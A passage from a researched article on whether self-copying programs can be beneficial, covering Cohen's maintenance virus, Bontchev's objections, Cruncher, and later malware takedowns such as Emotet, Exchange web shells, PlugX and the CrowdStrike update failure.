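Weaver and Ellis point out that an infected laptop defeats this rule if its owner takes it to another organization that uses the same range. A wrong entry in an ordinary vulnerability scanner affects only the computers it covers, but every copy of a nematode would carry the mistake and could spread from the computers it had wrongly infected. A token or a server would avoid the laptop problem, but anyone who can install tokens or run such a server can use ordinary patch management instead.

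## Whether any self-copying program can be beneficial

Outracing a harmful worm is about the hardest job for a self-copying program. Fred Cohen, the American computer scientist who formally defined the computer virus in the 1980s, has argued for decades that such programs can be useful for easier jobs, such as deleting leftover files on a network whose administrators have agreed to it. Most virus researchers have disagreed with him, some angrily.

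### Cohen's maintenance program

In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen calls technology a two-edged sword and regards copying as a technique like any other. He says a benevolent virus is simply one that somebody uses for good purposes, and that what counts as good depends on the context.

Cohen also thought that copying had advantages. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes his idea for programs that would move around a network and recruit computers as needed, so that they would outlast individual machines. In a 1991 magazine article he suggested automated bill collectors, small programs that would each handle one bill and change themselves according to the debtor's response. This puzzled readers of RISKS Digest (1991), a mailing list about the dangers of computers. Raymond Chen objected that the bill collector changed itself but did not reproduce, and that another of Cohen's examples,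 a program that cleared away temporary files, didn't need to reproduce. Richard Schumacher asked whether the bill collector kept a record of its transactions, since Cohen had presented the lack of a large permanent database as an advantage.

The cleanup program, which Cohen called a maintenance virus, was his best-developed example. Under the definitions used here it is a worm. Bontchev, Cohen's most thorough critic, describes how he tried to control it:

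- The program copies itself to a computer only if it finds a file with a particular name there. An administrator who wants the program creates this file as an invitation.
- Each copy records how much work it has done.
- A built-in mechanism ends copies that have not done enough.

The last two rules tie the number of copies to the amount of work. Suppose a network produces 1,000 unneeded files an hour, and a copy must delete at least ten an hour to survive. No more than 100 copies can last, however fast they multiply. Each copy needs only its own record, whereas the PARC worms counted one another over the network.

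But this limit depends on measuring the right thing. A faulty copy that deleted files people needed would have an excellent record and would outlive the careful copies. The danger is greater if the copies also change. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) describes an experiment in which Cohen's cleanup programs randomly altered their search strategies and the least wasteful strategies survived, but a strategy can waste little and still delete the wrong files.

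### The $1,000 prize

In 1991 Cohen's company, ASP, offered $1,000 for a useful virus in a contest meant to be annual. According to Virus Bulletin (1992), entrants could test their programs only where the system's administrator allowed it, and they could not reuse code from existing viruses. Cohen added that entries had to be well controlled, spread only with permission and include a way to remove them. He hoped to draw some virus writers into legitimate work.

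Virus Bulletin did not doubt Cohen's sincerity but thought "beneficial" was too vague to mean anything, and warned that others could add harmful instructions to the code that won his contest. Alan Solomon, who sold anti-virus software, estimated that a winning virus would cost computer users at least $20,000 just for the disk space to store one more detection pattern on all their machines. Cohen asked why anybody would scan for a program that spread only with permission. The likely answer is that scanner makers could not assume that every copy, altered or not, would obey the rules.

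In the same reply, Cohen wrote that some benevolent viruses had been "in safe use for 4 years" and had cut costs substantially. He did not name them or say where they ran.

There seems to be no record of anyone winning the prize or of an entry going into regular use. In July 1992, Virus Bulletin reported on a conference panel that discussed whether a useful virus could exist, and joked that nobody there had been clever enough to think of one. This is weak evidence, since most of the panel was hostile to the idea. One panelist, Mark Ludwig, ran a separate virus-writing contest that one year rewarded the smallest working virus, so not every mention of a virus-writing prize refers to Cohen's.

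### Twelve objections

Bontchev asked readers of Virus-L, an electronic forum about viruses, for every reason they could think of why a beneficial virus was a bad idea. In 1994 he published twelve, in three groups:

| Group | Objections |
|---|---|
| Technical | lack of control; difficulty of recognition; wasted resources; errors that nobody can recall; incompatibility; no advantage over ordinary programs |
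| Ethical and legal | unauthorized changes to data; loss of copyright or support; misuse by others; an excuse for irresponsible virus writers |
| Psychological | loss of trust in the computer; the bad name of the word "virus" |

He deliberately did not judge whether the reasons were good. He assumed that users cared about all of them, so a program would have to address them all before people accepted it as beneficial. The list therefore measures acceptability as much as harm, since an otherwise sound program could fail only because people dislike the word "virus".

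The objection about control is that a virus spreads unpredictably, because its spread depends on how people share software. Its author can test it on many kinds of computer, but a copy may reach a kind that did not exist at the time. A virus that asks permission before each infection can still cause harm. Bontchev gives the example of a hospital computer that runs life-critical equipment. If the virus interrupts an urgent program to ask its question, the patient may die before anybody answers.

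The recognition objection is that anti-virus software would have to let good viruses in and keep bad ones out. It rests partly on the premise that perfect virus detection is impossible, and Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, had already argued that defense was infeasible in large classes of systems. This is less of an obstacle here because anti-virus software can recognize an approved program without being able to judge every possible one. Integrity checkers are the practical difficulty, because they raise an alarm whenever a program file changes, whatever the cause. Bontchev writes that a false alarm costs as much as a real infection, because people waste time looking for a problem that isn't there.

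Bugs are harder to fix in a self-copying program than in an ordinary one, because the faulty copies are still spreading. Bontchev called replacing every faulty copy of a virus "almost untreatable". Hajime's author later avoided much of this difficulty with signed updates.

An attacker could also misuse a trusted virus by adding harmful code to it, which would then spread to all the computers that allow the virus to run. Anybody can tamper with an ordinary program too, but the altered program does not then copy itself to other computers.

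The effectiveness objection is that an ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of copying. An author can make copying safer by adding invitations, signatures and stop commands, but these don't show that copying was necessary.

Some of the lesser objections also came from experience. A lawyer with impaired sight asked Bontchev's center for help with a fairly harmless virus. The maker of the large-print software he relied on had refused to support it until he removed the virus and reinstalled it from clean originals.

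### Viruses that remove viruses

Several people had written viruses to remove other viruses, or to warn users when something else attached itself to a program. Bontchev found that these programs failed ten of the twelve tests, all but the two psychological ones.

His most concrete complaint is that such a virus would waste disk space. A scanner needs thousands of patterns to recognize known viruses, and this kind of virus would attach all of them to every program it protected. If the patterns took up 50 kilobytes and a disk held 200 programs, the copies would fill 10 megabytes, while an ordinary scanner would need only one 50-kilobyte copy.

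Moorer, then a computer science student at Mississippi State University, disagreed in *The Case for Beneficial Computer Viruses and Worms*. Moorer suggested that virus researchers keep a remedy ready in case one of their experiments escaped. The remedy would spread the same way as the escaped virus and delete itself after a set time.

Moorer supported this with a small simulation. Ten people share programs at random, and a virus spreads from one of them. After 25 steps, an eleventh person joins with the remedy, and the simulation runs for 75 more steps. Moorer reports that the remedy eventually removed the virus.

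The rules almost guarantee this result, given enough time, because the remedy always displaces the virus, never the reverse. The remedy also has no bugs and uses no computing resources. But 75 steps are not always enough. By a rough calculation from the rules, the remedy needs about 64 steps on average to reach every computer. In perhaps one run in four, the virus would still be on at least one computer when the remedy deleted itself, and the virus could then spread again.

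### Cruncher

Cohen suggested a virus that compressed the programs it infected, and according to Moorer, Cohen tested one successfully. Cruncher, which appeared by 1993, applied the idea on PCs. Eugene Kaspersky, who analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1993), was undecided whether a useful virus was possible, but thought that if one was, Cruncher could well be it.

Cruncher stayed in memory. When the user started a program, Cruncher added its own code to it, compressed the two together and wrote the result back to disk. The program unpacked itself in memory the next time it ran. A thoroughly infected disk had more free space than before and had lost no data.

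The same compression made Cruncher hard to detect. It used the method of DIET, a legitimate utility, so a scanner could not treat the unpacking code as a sign of infection. The compressed virus also looked different in each file because its compressed form depended on the program it infected. Kaspersky found that searching for two pieces of text in the virus caught about 75% of infected files. Catching more required unpacking every compressed program on the disk, which could take too long.

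Bontchev tested Cruncher against the twelve items on his list, and it failed at least eight. It asked permission before installing itself in memory. Users could tell it to install without asking, but not to stay out without asking, which Bontchev thought should have been the default. Some programs, including those for Windows, stopped working once Cruncher compressed them. An ordinary compressor would have broken them too, but only if somebody chose to compress them.

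Cruncher also put a copy of itself in every file it compressed, which an ordinary compressor did not have to do. Judging by its alias, Cruncher-4000, the second version was about 4,000 bytes long, so 200 infected programs would have carried as much as 800 kilobytes of virus code before compression. Cruncher still saved space, but less than an ordinary compressor would have.

There is also reason to doubt that Cruncher's author meant well. Bontchev says the author had released many other viruses that were far from beneficial. Cruncher's second version did not infect files whose names began with certain pairs of letters, including SC, CL and TB. Several of these pairs match anti-virus programs of the time, such as SCAN, CLEAN and TBSCAN, so the virus was probably avoiding programs that might detect it.

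### Ludwig's disk encryptor

Ludwig, a physicist who had left academic research and published books on virus writing, wrote a virus that encrypted disks with IDEA, a strong encryption method. The user chose a password, and nobody could read the disk without it.

The virus was supposed to ask the user before infecting a disk, but Bontchev cites reports that it sometimes infected the disk even after the user refused. Some integrity checkers automatically restored the part of the disk that the virus had changed, which made everything on the encrypted disk inaccessible. The program was also hard to use properly without its instructions, and copies made by infection did not include them.

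The virus encrypted each disk it infected, which took a long time and caused unexpected waits in normal use. Bontchev therefore found that the only practical way to use the program was to switch off its automatic spreading. Without it, the program was a usable encryption tool, though slower than most of its competitors.

This is the clearest test of effectiveness among his examples, because the same program ran both with and without copying. The encryption was useful, but the copying was only a hindrance. However, the test covers only one task, and spreading was unlikely to help with it because people generally want to choose which disks to encrypt.

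### The maintenance program's results

Cohen's maintenance program did much better. It changed no other programs, and administrators could check for incompatibilities before inviting it and shut it down by removing the invitations. Bontchev still had two serious objections.

The program recognized an invitation only by the file's name, so it could not verify who had created the file. It was also a short script that anyone could edit. An attacker could delete the line that checked for an invitation, add harmful code and release the result.

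Bontchev also thought the program was unnecessary. Computers on a network normally delete their own temporary files with a scheduled program, so the copying only added work. In a 1999 interview with Moorer, Cohen replied that his maintenance programs had used few resources and saved a great deal of human effort.

Both can be right, because Cohen compared his program with an administrator who does the work by hand, and Bontchev compared it with a scheduled program. The scheduled program seems the fairer comparison. Somebody has to install it on every computer, but somebody also has to put an invitation file on every computer. An administrator with a quick way to distribute the invitations could distribute the cleanup program the same way. Nobody seems to have measured Cohen's program and a scheduled one on the same network.

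### A program that waits for a signed invitation

Bontchev did not conclude that all self-copying programs were bad. He thought people had gone wrong by taking a real virus and adding something useful to it. He advised starting with a harmless, useful program and then considering whether copying would improve it. He proposed distributing such programs like this:

1. A company places the program in a public repository, which passes it to other repositories. The company publishes a signed announcement with a public key for checking the program.
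2. An administrator who wants the program checks the announcement and posts a signed invitation, saying which program is wanted and where it may enter.
3. The nearest repository sends a copy.
4. The copy proves its identity with a digital signature before the computer accepts it. The same check detects accidental damage in transit.
5. If the administrator agrees, the computer can then supply the program to others nearby that have invited it.

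The program must be self-contained, alter no other software and run only one copy per computer. Updates and stop messages must be signed. An administrator can stop the copy on a particular computer with a message signed with that computer's key, and an outsider can't forge that message to shut down a program the site depends on.

In Bontchev's scheme, a program does nothing until somebody asks for it. He preferred these active invitations to Cohen's invitation files because if many programs roamed the internet looking for such files, their checking alone could overload it.

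In Bontchev's design, the program signs with its own private key. If that key travelled inside the program, anyone who received a copy could extract the key and sign forgeries. It would be safer for the company to sign each version before release and keep the key to itself.

With that change, the scheme deals with most of the list. It can't stop virus writers from using good programs as an excuse, and Bontchev suggested avoiding the word "virus". It also can't guarantee that an invited program is free of bugs, but it does ensure that administrators know where the program came from and have a way to stop it.

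The safety comes mainly from giving up automatic growth. Each new copy needs another invitation, so the number of copies can't rise faster than administrators ask for them. Moorer, who was sympathetic to beneficial viruses, said that with so many constraints it would be much easier to download the program and run it. Copying still helps only in the fifth step, because it spreads the work of supplying the program over many computers.

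### Whether anti-virus updates copy themselves

Bontchev's most successful example of a beneficial self-copying program updated the anti-virus software on a company network. When a PC logs in, a program on the server checks the PC's scanner and offers a new version if the scanner is out of date. If the user accepts, the scanner is updated and the PC restarts. Users who refuse can't use the network. This saved a lot of work, because visiting thousands of PCs every month would have been impractical.

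He counts this as a virus under Cohen's definition because the anti-virus package copies parts of itself to other computers. Cohen's definition is that broad. Its mathematical form describes a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A sequence of symbols is a virus for that machine if running it leads the machine to write the sequence, or an evolved version, elsewhere on the tape. The definition does not mention harm, permission or further spreading. It therefore includes a compiler that compiles its own source code, and even DISKCOPY, a program for duplicating disks, when it duplicates a disk that contains it.

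Bontchev himself complained that the wording did not require a copy to make further copies. If that were required, his best example would hardly qualify, because he adds that the server need not send the copying code to the PCs. On a network of 1,000 PCs, the server would make all 1,000 copies. A faulty version could still cause trouble on every PC, but an administrator could stop its distribution at the server. In the earlier cases, the programs that got out of control could keep making new copies from existing ones.

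In a larger version of the scheme, the package also copies itself from server to server. That is closer to a worm, but the company owns the servers and can list them.

Another of Bontchev's examples fits the ordinary meaning better. In the early days of personal computers, floppy disks often carried their own copies of the operating system. Somebody proposed that the system check every disk it used and replace any older version with its own. An updated disk could then start another computer, which would update more disks. Users could choose whether the system updated disks always, never or only after asking. Bontchev thinks the idea never became popular because it still broke some of his conditions.

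He concludes that the two sides disagree mainly because they define a virus differently, and he is largely right. Under Cohen's definition, beneficial viruses obviously exist, and Cohen told Alive that it was unethical to deny this. If a virus is instead a program that spreads where nobody asked for it, then almost by definition it can't be beneficial.

But neither definition settles whether programs that copy themselves over many generations, and only to computers where they are welcome, are worth having, and people still disagree about this. The PARC worms show that such programs can be worth having, at least on one local network with a working stop command. Cohen's maintenance program had similar limits, but the case for it is weaker because it could have done its work without copying itself.

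### Later proposals and "righteous malware"

A 2014 profile of Cohen by the Viterbi engineering school at USC, where he had studied, reports that he still believed in benevolent viruses and still gave maintenance as his example.

Other people kept proposing good viruses without his precautions. WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008), by David Harley of the security company ESET, describes the good virus as an old idea that people reinvent every so often. In 2011, the journalist John Breeden suggested a virus that would secretly install itself on computers without anti-virus software and protect them. Harley wrote on WeLiveSecurity that forcing owners to protect their machines was a defensible moral position, but that secret installation would be illegal in many countries. He did not consider all of Bontchev's objections insurmountable, but he thought overcoming them would take a great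 deal of effort for very little progress.

By then governments were also using self-spreading code. *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014), a paper by two ESET employees for a conference on cyber conflict, introduced the term "righteous malware" for software that somebody deploys without authorization to gain an advantage in a conflict or for a cause, believing this to be justified. Unlike a good virus, which is supposed to help the computer's owner, righteous malware helps whoever deploys it and usually harms the owner.

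Cobb and Lee recommended Bontchev's twelve objections as a basic checklist for anyone planning such an operation. They applied it to an imagined government virus that would trace an attack to its source and disable the computers there, and they saw problems in all twelve areas. For example, the virus might damage computers it passed through, and criminals might turn the code against the taxpayers who had paid for it. Cobb and Lee pointed out that software companies test their products far more thoroughly and still have engineers standing by at every launch for problems nobody predicted.

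They also wrote that the consensus among anti-virus researchers had not changed in twenty years. They belong to that profession, and its companies sell the alternative, so the arguments deserve more weight than the consensus.

Cobb and Lee added a risk that was not on the 1994 list: people may find out who was responsible. Many early virus writers were proud to take credit, but a government may want to deny its involvement, and the people who did the work may one day talk. Secrecy also rules out most of Bontchev's remedies. His scheme requires a public announcement, a signature that shows where the program came from, and an invitation from the computer's owner. Owners will not invite a program that a government is using to disable their computers.

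## Repairing many computers without self-copying

Bontchev compared Cohen's maintenance program with a scheduled program that an administrator installs on every computer. Repair worms also have alternatives that don't copy themselves. Organizations routinely send patches to thousands of computers, and police forces have removed malicious programs from computers whose owners didn't know the programs were there. When one of these efforts goes wrong, self-copying can't be the reason.

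### Patch management

Organizations ordinarily keep their computers up to date through patch management. An administrator keeps a list of the machines and installs a small update program, called an agent, on each one. The agent contacts a central server and installs the updates it provides. Before releasing a patch, staff try it on test machines, as the US Navy was doing when Welchia arrived. They then release it in stages, starting with a small group of computers. If something breaks, they stop the release and, where possible, use the agents to uninstall the patch.

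A rare fault may not show up in a small group. Suppose again that a patch breaks one computer in 1,000, and that an organization has 100,000 computers:

| Computers that get the patch first | Chance that at least one breaks | Average number broken |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| all 100,000 | nearly 100% | 100 |

Trying the repair on a first group of 3,000 computers will probably expose the fault, so that about three computers break instead of 100. Somebody still has to wait long enough for the failures to appear and then notice them. A repair worm normally has no such pause, because its early copies immediately start making more.

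Weaver and Ellis argued that patch management makes repair worms unnecessary wherever owners would agree to accept a worm. An owner who can prepare a computer to accept a repair worm can install an update agent on it instead. Each agent updates only the computer it is installed on, and its behavior is easier to test because it is more predictable than a worm's.

Patch management can also be faster than a repair worm. A worm has to find each target and open a connection to it. A patch server already has the addresses, can keep connections open and, on a suitable network, can send the same data to every machine at once. Speed matters because a repair worm that started slightly late in the race saved less than 3% of the computers.

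To keep unlisted machines off a network, Weaver and Ellis recommended attestation, in which the network checks each computer that tries to connect and refuses any that lack the required software. They admitted that all this costs money for software, testing and site-wide rules, but they thought a well-run company needed most of it anyway for ordinary updates.

The argument is convincing for a company's own network, but Weaver and Ellis limit it to "networks that are controlled", and many computers are on networks that nobody controls in this sense. No administrator has a list of the world's home routers, and a small firm's forgotten server may have no agent. Even an agent may fail to repair a computer that an intruder already controls, because malicious programs often disable security software. Weaver and Ellis point out that a repair worm has much the same difficulty.

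### Emotet

Some malicious programs provide another way to reach unmanaged computers because they regularly check a server for instructions. Anyone who takes over the server can send them a command to stop.

Emotet was a program that spread mainly through email and installed other criminals' software, including programs that stole banking passwords. In January 2021, police and other authorities from eight countries took control of its servers. Eurojust and Europol announced the operation in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

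An FBI affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes how police outside the United States took control of copies of Emotet. About every fifteen minutes, each copy tried to contact the servers on a built-in list. The police replaced an Emotet update on one server with their own file, and the copies downloaded it as they would any other update. The file gave them new encryption keys and a new list of servers, all under police control. Emotet's operators could no longer reach those copies, and the police servers recorded the infected computers' addresses so that somebody could warn the owners.

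The file also contained an uninstall routine with a date. Hasherezade and Segura, who analyzed it for the security company Malwarebytes, note that the first report gave the date as 25 March. The real date was 25 April, because the code counted months from zero.

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which led the removal, said it had to identify the infected computers to secure evidence and let their owners clean them completely. Hasherezade and Segura also thought the delay might give administrators time to look for other infections. The delay was sensible because the police file did not remove anything that Emotet had already installed.

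SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the routine ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's clock. The routine deleted the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the program's file. There seem to be no reports that it damaged any computers.

It is less clear how many computers the operation reached. According to the FBI affidavit, 1.6 million computers worldwide were infected with Emotet between April 2020 and January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. Only about 2,000 American computers had received the police file by 19 February. In April, the BKA said it had redirected more than 50,000 systems, while WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) says roughly one million infected systems remained. The BKA's figure is probably the better guide, because the redirected copies contacted servers set up for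 the police. The 1.6 million figure covers almost ten months, and many of those computers may have lost Emotet before the operation began.

Each country also needed its own legal authority. The FBI used Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the US criminal procedure rules, which lets one judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. Foreign police had placed the file, but the FBI sought warrants "out of an abundance of caution" in case a court considered the operation a joint one. The BKA described its part as gathering evidence under criminal procedure. The Dutch relied on a new law that allowed "legal hacking", according to the German prosecutors' office in the case, the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main.

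One German commentator argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its legal powers, even though the operation was a success. The FBI affidavit describes the new keys and server list but does not mention the uninstall date, and WaterISAC reports that it is unclear whether the April removal covered American computers.

Emotet came back that autumn. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2021), warned that a new variant had begun to arrive on computers already infected with TrickBot, another malicious program. The police had removed copies of Emotet, but somebody could still distribute new ones.

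### Exchange servers

In early 2021, hackers used vulnerabilities in Microsoft Exchange to break into thousands of email servers. They left web shells, small scripts that let them return and run commands on the servers. Microsoft announced the vulnerabilities on 2 March, and many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained at the end of the month.

The FBI doubted that the remaining owners would act. An agent explains in the affidavit published with the US Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) that the scripts were hard to find because they had unique names and locations, and that some owners lacked the skill to remove them. A judge approved the operation for 14 days from 9 April, under the same rule as the Emotet warrants.

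The FBI had a list of the scripts' exact locations. It used each script's password to get in, saved a copy of the script as evidence and sent the server a command to delete only that file. The FBI had already tested the command on its own server, where nothing else changed, and had briefed an outside expert on the code.

The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* reports that the operation removed the scripts from hundreds of computers, and mentions no side effects. But the FBI did not patch the servers or look for other hacking tools, so attackers could break in again through the same hole if the owner did nothing.

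Deleting a web shell also removes a sign of the break-in, and Cheese's repairs had the same drawback in 2001. Unlike Cheese's author, the FBI kept copies of the web shells and tried to tell the computers' owners. It emailed the owners whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to pass the message on to the others.

Like the owners of computers that Welchia entered, these owners had not consented. They did have some of the protections Jacobson had in the vaccination case, since a law authorized the search, a judge reviewed it and a known agency carried it out. But the judge heard only from the government, and the owners learned of the search too late to object.

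### PlugX

PlugX is a remote-control program that Chinese state-linked hackers have used for years. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda gave it the ability to copy itself to USB drives, which could carry it to computers with no network connection. Under the definitions used here, this version is a virus, although its investigators call it a worm.

Its copies received commands from a single internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia obtained that address for $7. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, Sekoia expected a few thousand victims, but 90,000 to 100,000 different addresses contacted its server every day. More than 2.5 million did so over six months.

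In *Unplugging PlugX*, Sekoia researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) described how easy it was to send commands to the copies. PlugX did not use public-key cryptography to check who sent the commands, so anyone who controlled the address could send them. The abandoned network was therefore still dangerous, because a criminal could have bought the address just as cheaply.

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to remove PlugX:

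- PlugX already had a self-delete command. A single reply from the server could trigger it, and the same reply worked on every computer. It left the USB drive infected, however, and the drive could infect the computer again.
- Sekoia could send a clean-up program in six replies. This removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive that was plugged in at the time.

The researchers called the second method "very intrusive". PlugX hid the owner's files in a special folder on the drive, and the clean-up program moved them back and deleted files that PlugX had collected. Paganini (2024), in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, quotes Sekoia's conclusion that no single command could eliminate PlugX, because some copies were on unplugged drives or on computers with no internet connection.

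Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every computer that contacted it, but it left that choice to police forces and cybersecurity authorities in each country because a private company that changed computers around the world might face legal trouble. It was difficult to tell which country a computer was in, since it may connect through a satellite provider or a private network based elsewhere. Sekoia therefore asked each authority to list the networks it was willing to clean, and offered access to the clean-up system for three months.

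This gave the decision to somebody accountable, but it left most of the computers infected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infections, 22 showed interest in removing them and ten went ahead, mainly with the simpler method. French prosecutors had started the operation in July 2024 as part of a criminal investigation.

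Across the ten countries, Sekoia's system sent 59,475 clean-up replies to 5,539 addresses, an average of nearly 11 per address. Several computers may have shared an address, or drives may have reinfected computers that Sekoia had already cleaned. In an updated report of 26 December 2024, which The Hacker News (2024) quotes, the company wrote that it was not surprised by the low number of addresses, because these were not the most infected countries and some had listed only certain networks.

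The United States, one of the most infected countries, ran its part under nine successive warrants. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the FBI's request for the last warrant, describes the procedure. Working with French police, the FBI queried each copy of PlugX for the computer's address and sent the self-delete command only if the address was American. The copy then deleted its files and startup entries, stopped itself and removed what was left. The FBI had tested the command and found no effect on legitimate files.

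By 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the PlugX control server since September 2023, but home computers often change address, so the share of infected computers that the FBI cleaned is unknown. The FBI notified owners afterwards through their internet providers because it feared that early publicity would let the hackers change PlugX.

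All three clean-ups sent commands from a few places, and no cleaned computer passed the repair on to another. If a command had proved harmful, the police could have stopped sending it. But they might not have been able to repair computers that had already received it, a problem that occurred on a much larger scale in July 2024.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers running Falcon a file of new detection rules. The file crashed them. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights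 over five days.

CrowdStrike found that the crash happened because the new rules needed 21 inputs and Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have. An ordinary program might have crashed alone, but this part of Falcon ran inside the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had a testing process, but a bug in its automatic checker let the file through. Earlier rules of the same type had worked because they did not use the twenty-first input. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution applied to rule files, which the company sent to everyone at once to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

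A staged release would almost certainly have prevented most of the damage. Unlike the one-in-1,000 fault in the table, this one crashed computers soon after they loaded the file, so a first group of a few dozen would have exposed it. Even if CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and waited, it would have limited the damage to about 85,000.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off or offline during the 78 minutes. It did little for those that had already crashed, because they loaded the bad file each time they started and usually crashed again before they could download the corrected one. Some recovered after repeated restarts, when the download finished before the next crash. For most of the others, somebody had to start Windows in a special repair mode and delete the file, often after finding a long recovery key for an encrypted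 disk. By 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

PARC's researchers had the same problem with their 100 crashed Altos, which could not receive a stop packet. Self-copying helped crash the Altos but played no part in the CrowdStrike failure. The need to revive many machines by hand therefore arises when faulty code cuts them off from the network, however it reached them.

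Central distribution can also do this damage faster than most worms. CrowdStrike crashed an average of about 109,000 computers a minute because of the speed that Weaver and Ellis counted as an advantage of patch management.

But once CrowdStrike withdrew the file, no more computers received it. If the file had spread from customer to customer, working copies could have kept spreading after the company stopped sending it. Customers also knew whose file it was, and CrowdStrike published removal instructions the same day. In 1988, by contrast, teams at Berkeley and MIT had to work overnight to reconstruct an unknown program.

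Customers also had a company to hold responsible. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue claims that included gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates and had not authorized this one. Customers had agreed to install Falcon, but CrowdStrike's central control over updates did not settle whether they had agreed to every file it might send.

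### An emergency without a central switch

CrowdStrike could update its customers' computers within minutes because Falcon installed rule files automatically. In the Exchange emergency of 2021, Microsoft could publish a patch, but server owners had to install it.

Publishing the patch also drew attention to the holes. The first attackers had been using them since January, and in early March other hacking groups began to attack servers that still lacked the patch. The US Department of Justice's Exchange affidavit cites public reports that hackers may have broken into the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide. Some of those break-ins happened before Microsoft released the patch.

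Microsoft's patch had been out for 26 days when Blaster arrived in 2003. Owners of Exchange servers had only days before the other groups joined the attacks, which left little time to test the Exchange patch before installing it.
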